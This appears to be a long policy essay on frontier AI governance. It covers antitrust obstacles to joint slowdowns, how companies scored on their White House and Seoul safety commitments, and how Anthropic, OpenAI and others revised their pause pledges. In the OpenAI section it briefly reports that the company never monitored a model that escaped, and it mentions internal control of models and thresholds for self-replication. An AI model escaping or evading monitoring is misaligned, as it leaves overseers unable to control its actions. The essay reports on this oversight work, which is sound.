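Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by explaining their reasons. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that an agreement to limit output is a standard example of a *per se* violation. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

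A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

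A company that slows down alone runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with its competitors. The risk grows with the features that would make a joint slowdown credible, such as firm promises, duties to notify one another, verification and consequences for cheating. Any of them could help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. In an intermediate version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

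Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI) of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying users in the country. According to Huamani, they also cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an early sign of coordination. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

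The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the replies to Amodei are weak evidence of one. Some said little more than "Dario is right", and none named a speed limit, a start date or a penalty. Courts can also infer an agreement from how companies behave, so the lack of a signed document doesn't settle the matter. The vagueness that makes the replies weak as commitments is probably the companies' best defence. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case was still going in November, when a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

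Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its own work, Tom's Hardware reported. Altman is right about embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them separately. His argument would be much weaker if OpenAI wanted to agree on a speed limit with its rivals.

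The White House Accord, which came eleven days after the lawsuit, probably helps only a little with this problem. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from useful cooperation such as joint testing and sharing information. A presidential invitation to meet should make their lawyers less worried about such scrutiny.

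But a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary accord. The Justice Department might choose not to sue over the meetings, but state attorneys general and private customers still could. The clause also doesn't cover pace, only safety standards, so if executives used a meeting to agree on a slowdown, the accord would give them no obvious protection and the minutes could be used as evidence against them.

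In an earlier article for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Felstead proposed that federal agencies state in published guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The guidance would reassure companies but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. He thinks a law would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A law would also reach companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei called regulation the most effective method of pacing. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes that passage and makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture, with Anthropic as a main beneficiary.

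### Does good practice spread?

Amodei has long argued that competition can also push companies towards safety without any agreement between them, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained how this works in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

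If he is right, a safety practice can pay for itself. Suppose a company promises to admit outside evaluators, and doing so attracts better engineers. The company may then lose money by breaking its promise. In that case *g* is negative, and the company will keep its word even if nobody is checking. The company also needs no agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law is not an obstacle.

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, made on the day of the essay, is a good example of a practice spreading. It is less clear that hiring was the reason, since Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks. Amodei's broader evidence is his own experience as an employer, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there. If so, rivals would overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. That might still lead them to do the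 right thing, but the effect would fade once they noticed their mistake.

Job candidates can also reward only what they can see, and they care about other things too. An engineer might choose a company because it publishes its safety tests. Fewer would choose one because it had fallen a year behind its competitors, particularly if they were paid in shares. The Race to the Top is therefore more likely to lead companies to use evaluators and publish safety reports than to slow down.

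Amodei admits that his approach also has a drawback, since it works better for a company in the lead, and a leading company speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, since Amodei thinks the approach also works to some extent from behind. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

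The trade is worthwhile if Anthropic's example reduces the risk by more than the lost research time would have. Suppose its example cuts the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points but brings dangerous systems a year closer. The world is better off with Anthropic in the lead if a year of safety research would have cut the chance by one point, but worse off if it would have cut it by three. Nobody knows the real figures, but Amodei's view of them has changed. In September, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, Anthropic may have lost little useful research time by speeding up the field in 2023, but would lose a lot by doing so today.

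## Scoring companies against what they signed

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 named an outside judge, so academics and campaigners took on the checking, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves. One group gave OpenAI 83% and another gave it a D+. Both marks may be fair, because the first group compared OpenAI with what it had promised and the second with what experts think it should be doing.

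### Eight commitments, thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments: the seven companies of July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company's compliance score is the share of indicators it passed.

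The researchers used only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, so leaks and newspaper reports didn't count for or against it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% isn't very high. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as promises to protect children that didn't specify how.

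The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83% (25 of the 30) and Apple came last with 13% (4 of the 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34% |
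| Watermark AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Study harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored highest on watermarking, and many of them passed without taking any action. For example, the researchers gave Anthropic all four points by default because its models produced no images or sound.

The first three commitments in the table are the most relevant to existential safety, and they account for ten of the 30 indicators. The companies average just under 40% on those ten. All sixteen passed one easy indicator by belonging to a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, and this accounts for about a quarter of their passes. OpenAI and Anthropic each passed nine of the ten, and no other company passed more than six.

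### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards. To score the promise to protect unreleased weights, Wang and colleagues first identified three duties in the text: keep the weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff whose job requires it.

Next, they decided what would count as evidence. The controls had to protect weights in particular, so good general practice in cloud security didn't count, and neither did limits on access to data or code. Then they searched each company's documents and gave one point for each duty they found evidence of.

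| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Pass: describes controls that need two people | Pass: describes secure research environments | Pass: describes how its cloud service protects weights |
| Insider threats | Pass: its safety framework refers to a programme | Fail: no evidence | Fail: no evidence for its flagship model |
| Limited access | Fail: mentions access controls, but not for weights | Pass: describes a service that controls access to weights | Fail: no evidence |
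| Score | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Microsoft also scored 67% and Google 33%. The other eleven companies scored zero, which brings the average down to 17%.

One of those eleven is Palantir, which doesn't develop frontier models as far as the researchers know. In their detailed tables, they instead give Palantir all three points by default, which raises the average to 23%. Stability AI also scored zero, although it releases model weights openly and the promise covered only unreleased ones. Some companies therefore scored zero more because the promise didn't fit them than because their security was careless. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company.

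The passes are also modest achievements. A company can pass the indicator on insider threats by showing that it has a programme, even if a competent spy could get past it. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

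### Who published a framework by February 2025?

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks. In December 2025 the list included frameworks from twelve companies, ten of which had signed in Seoul.

| Record | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Already had a framework when they signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
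| Published one between the two summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft on time and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Had none on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) |

Deciding what counts as a framework is partly a matter of judgement, so another tracker might score a company or two differently. xAI is the hardest case. It published its draft on the day the summit opened, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, and took six. A lenient scorer would say xAI met the Seoul deadline, but a strict one would disagree, because the draft didn't yet cover any of xAI's models and so didn't establish when the company would hold one back.

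The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies more recently. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks and updated them, while Mistral and Z.ai still had none, more than a year after the deadline. The reviewers found no procedure in xAI's final version connecting its thresholds to release decisions, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

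Companies that didn't sign in Seoul also varied. Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published frameworks, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. In the Index's small group of nine, nationality predicts publication better than signing does. All five companies with a framework are American or American-owned, and the other four are not. Neither of the two non-signatories has a framework, but nor do two of the seven signatories.

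The timing is better evidence that the promise mattered. The signatories had almost nine months, yet Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published in early February 2025, and xAI rushed out a draft. Six companies probably wouldn't have done that in the same fortnight without the deadline. Some of them may have been planning a framework already, in which case the promise changed only the date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have prompted those. Later updates are harder to credit to Seoul because US and European legal deadlines were approaching by then.

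### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, grades companies on safety practices whether or not the companies promised to follow them. For the fourth edition of its Index, its staff collected evidence from company documents, news reports and a survey until 3 June 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

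The staff sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six domains and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert assigned letter grades in the domains they knew about and could decide how to weight each indicator. They graded against a fixed standard, so every company could have earned an A. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

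The existential safety domain has four indicators. Experts look at whether the company has published a credible strategy for extreme risks, how it monitors and controls the models it uses internally, what safety research it publishes, and how much it supports outside researchers.

| Company | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Overall score out of 4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
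| Anthropic | D | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not included | F | 0.33 |

Companies did worse here than in any other domain. The experts found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. One expert called Anthropic's plan to reduce the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because spotting a dangerous intention doesn't stop the model from acting on it.

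Grades for existential safety have barely changed. The Independent reported that no company got above a D in the December 2025 edition and that five failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gained a third of a grade each. That change is too small to interpret, especially as the panel gained a new member and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts disagreed.

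Overall grades have changed more. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. On the July 2026 scorecard, Anthropic has a C+ and the other two each have a C. xAI has fallen from a D- to an F. The institute has changed some of its indicators, so these comparisons are rough, but the leading companies seem to have improved their testing and reporting more than their plans for controlling very powerful AI.

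The institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator belongs to the existential safety domain, but both can affect the overall score. The experts include David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, one of the nonprofits behind "Pacing the Frontier". People who think the danger is severe will probably demand more of a plan before calling it adequate, so a less worried panel might well give higher grades but rank the companies in the same order.

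None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators measures whether a company has a plan to control AI more capable than people, so OpenAI could score 83% on its promises and still get a D+ here.

### What a pass or a fail can tell us

Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven and get no credit if it told nobody. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company, runs a strict programme against insider threats but keeps quiet about it so that thieves can't study it. Halden fails the indicator, while a rival whose own programme consists of one part-time employee passes by putting up a web page describing such a programme.

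Wang and colleagues accept that security can be a good reason for secrecy, but argue that companies could disclose more, since at least one company passed each of the three indicators on model weights. They also argue that public promises deserve public evidence. That demand is reasonable, but it means a low score can come from secrecy, a broken promise or both.

The passes have the opposite weakness, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers did reject some claims. When Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, they did not count anything that was already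 public.

Careful assessors can disagree about the same programme. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably met it. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its bounty on the grounds that it had expanded the programme to cover such problems.

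A pass also doesn't show how well a company did the work. OpenAI passed the indicator on internal testing. Transformer noted, however, that a whistleblower had told The Washington Post the company rushed its tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week.

The Future of Life Institute uses investigative journalism, but it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral a little credit for signing relevant safety commitments, although none of them had published a framework. A company's higher grade can't be evidence that signing works if signing itself raises the grade.

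### Would the signatories have acted anyway?

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 42.5%. The second group signed only two months after the first, and both had at least 15 months before the scoring, so timing is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

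Part of the gap also comes from the scoring method. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and membership alone earned two of the 30 points. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%.

The deeper problem is selection, since careful companies may be more willing to sign. Suppose ten careful companies each meet 70% of a pledge's points and ten careless ones each meet 40%, whether or not they sign. If eight careful companies and two careless ones sign, the signatories average 64% and the others 46%, a gap of 18 points, even though the pledge has not changed any company's behaviour.

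Wang and colleagues looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done before it signed. For example, OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed at the White House. The promise might have helped OpenAI keep or expand the bounty, but it can't have been the reason for starting it.

To separate selection from effect, researchers would need to score companies before and after they sign, and score similar companies that didn't sign over the same period. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

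| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Similar companies that didn't | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The signatories scored 15 points higher before they signed, a gap that reflects which companies chose to sign. They then improved by 15 points, but the other companies improved by 10 without signing, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for safety reports. The estimated effect of the pledge is the remaining 5 points. This assumes that the signatories would have improved by the same 10 points without the pledge. If they signed because they were already planning to do more, the estimate is too high.

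A comparison within each company would partly solve this problem. Researchers could list safety practices that a pledge covers and similar ones that it leaves out, then see whether signatories improved more on the first list. A company's general attitude to safety should affect both lists, so a difference between them would be better evidence that the promise mattered. In the cleanest test, a government would invite a random half of a large group of developers to sign, then compare all the invited developers, including those who refused, with the rest. Governments are unlikely to do this with the few frontier companies, but it might be possible with smaller developers.

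No study appears to have made any of these comparisons for AI safety pledges. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, though a company would have a reason to exaggerate. The Future of Life Institute grades companies repeatedly and includes some that didn't sign in Seoul, but it published its first grades after both the White House and Seoul commitments, so there are no earlier grades to compare them with.

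The Paris Call of November 2026 allows a better comparison, because Google, Meta and xAI build frontier models but didn't sign it. Researchers could score these three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI on independent testing, incident warnings and shutdown mechanisms now, and again in a year. Audits would be a poor measure because Google, Meta and xAI promised outside audits in the White House Accord. With only five companies, a new chief executive or a serious accident at one of them could easily swing the result.

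## Promises rewritten before they came due

A company that writes its own safety framework rarely has to break it, because it can change the framework first. Suppose a company called Halden has a framework that forbids releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a virus unless filters block 99% of the dangerous answers. Halden's new model has this ability, and its filters block only 90%. The board lowers the requirement to 90% the day before Halden releases the model, so the release complies with the framework in force that day.

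Anthropic's rules would allow the same sequence. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This leaves a good public record, but outsiders get no notice period in which to object.

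Companies need some freedom to amend their pledges. A company writing in 2023 about models that didn't exist yet was sure to get things wrong, and sticking to a useless test makes nobody safer. But it is hard to tell whether a company changed a promise because it learned something or because the promise had become burdensome.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous models, mostly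 undefined.

Anthropic loosened some details of its policy in October 2024. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 allowed six months between rounds instead of three, because the shorter schedule had rushed the work. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would now prompt more tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. But Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

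A smaller revision in May 2025 is more revealing. The ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left all sophisticated insiders off that list, where the previous version had left off only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argues that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also argues that few employees could steal the weights. But one employee who stole them and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

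### What version 3.0 changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control became one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

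It still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or rivals have, a "highly capable" model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
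| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The situation in the last row is probably the most realistic. Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so it doesn't have to delay when it is uncertain about them.

"Highly capable" is also defined narrowly. In version 3.0, it described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build but did little for AI research would trigger neither promise to delay. For that danger, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

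Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it must say so when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model.

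Anthropic is still bound by the promise of restraint it made in Seoul. Version 3.0 doesn't openly contradict that promise, since each signatory sets its own thresholds. But the promise restrains Anthropic very little if the company can go ahead with a model it considers dangerous because a rival's is no safer.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer study the strongest models.

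Anthropic (2026) also explains that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

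Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the higher safety levels, but they moved slowly. It cites the research institute RAND, which says that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A strict reading of the old policy might therefore have led to an indefinite pause. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for retreating openly, since quietly redefining the levels would have been harder to criticise.

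Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more candid reason. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he said the original rules had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models didn't have the capabilities in question. If a company has to stop when its model crosses a threshold, the people running the tests have a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Strict promises do have this weakness, but an outside judge would also fix it. Model Republic blames the practice of letting companies write their own rules and assess themselves.

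The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among actions he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's image. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including strict biological filters, delaying a model called Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. These are decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show that it was right to drop this promise.

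The timing also weakens the argument from competition. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The main change was in its expectation that governments would step in before the promise became burdensome.

### Moving the threshold for AI research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some of the changes made it stricter, such as one that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover. That is a welcome statement of its attitude, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

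Anthropic's revision of 8 July narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is highly capable. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but other obstacles kept the overall pace the same, because the existing trend might just be continuing. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

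That is a reasonable interpretation of the threshold's purpose, but it came at a convenient time. By autumn, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks. Anthropic did disclose the change, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on it.

The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary on Techkoll, a Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles. If that part was the threshold for AI research, Anthropic would now be committed to a delay only in the two situations in the table.

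### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added an escape clause before it needed one. It published the second version of its safety framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions. OpenAI would first:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
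- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI met it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk.

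Even so, the clause is stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect. OpenAI's requirements stay in place if it doesn't know how careful its rivals are, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies in that situation.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism and that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better, especially on the danger from misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since OpenAI hadn't said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

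On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI cited that finding and the attack on Hugging Face in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

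OpenAI had already tightened its practices. It required stronger isolation for jobs that run AI-written code, and monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company also admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

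In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further steps. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. But no new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December. Until one does, OpenAI could presumably relax many of these practices without amending the framework.

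There is no sign that OpenAI used its adjustment clause during these months. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, said that OpenAI had called its recent pause costly and said it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common standards and prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, but it left open who would enforce this.

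### Google DeepMind, Meta and the figure of nine in twelve

The Future of Life Institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. It said some of the four companies had made their promises depend on competitors, but did not name those companies.

The case against Google DeepMind is fairly clear, because the institute told it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The case against Meta is weaker, because the institute's main recommendations to Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, and it gave Meta some credit for adding provisions on loss of control. Axios repeated the finding about all four companies but gave no dates or wording for Google DeepMind or Meta.

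A picture caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 column in The Business Times, gives a much larger figure. It says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure, but it cites no source.

The numbers may come from METR, though this is a guess. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. An earlier edition (METR, 2025) compared nine newer frameworks with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it didn't say that the nine companies had moved their thresholds. The best-supported count of companies that weakened a pledge to pause is four, and the evidence on Meta is thin.

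### A test for revisions

Three questions help to separate learning from retreat:

1. Did the company announce the change before its models came near the threshold?
2. Did it cite evidence that it lacked when it made the promise?
3. Did it loosen only what had become costly?

A yes to either of the first two questions suggests learning, and a yes to the last suggests retreat. Timing matters mainly when a company loosens a promise, since few people would object if it strengthened one late.

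| Revision | Before the threshold was near? | New evidence? | Loosened only what was costly? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer gaps between tests | Probably | Yes, its own rushed tests | No, it also added a threshold | Mostly learning |
| Anthropic, May 2025: no defence required against sophisticated insiders | No, the standard took effect that month | No, only an argument | Yes | A small retreat |
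| Anthropic, February 2026: pledge to pause dropped | No | Some | Mostly | Mostly retreat |
| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower threshold for AI research | Probably not | No, only an argument | Hard to tell | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025: adjustment clause | Yes, for Critical hacking ability | None cited | Loosened nothing immediately | An option to retreat later |
| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter practices | No | Yes, the Hugging Face attack and Astra | No, it tightened them | Learning, but late |
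| Google DeepMind and Meta: weaker pledges to pause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Can't be judged |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the most important case and the most debatable. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which was true by its own assessment. But two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Its evidence about ambiguous tests was new and useful, but it could have responded by moving the thresholds or finding an outside judge, without dropping its promise to pause.

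Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said it had implemented "at reasonable costs", and dropped the promise it expected to become much more expensive. The Risk Reports and outside reviews suggest that the change was not purely a retreat, because they take work and can embarrass the company.

Anthropic also replaced some of its requirements with public goals that it doesn't regard as binding. It says it will try not to weaken these goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", which is close to the third question in the test. It has met some of them so far. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic chose that goal with "moderate confidence" that it could succeed, and it judged the result itself.

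If pausing alone would have let careless companies take the lead in AI development, Anthropic was right to withdraw its promise to pause, though it should not have made the promise unconditionally. Even then, the withdrawal gives other people less reason to rely on Anthropic's remaining promises once keeping them requires sacrifice.

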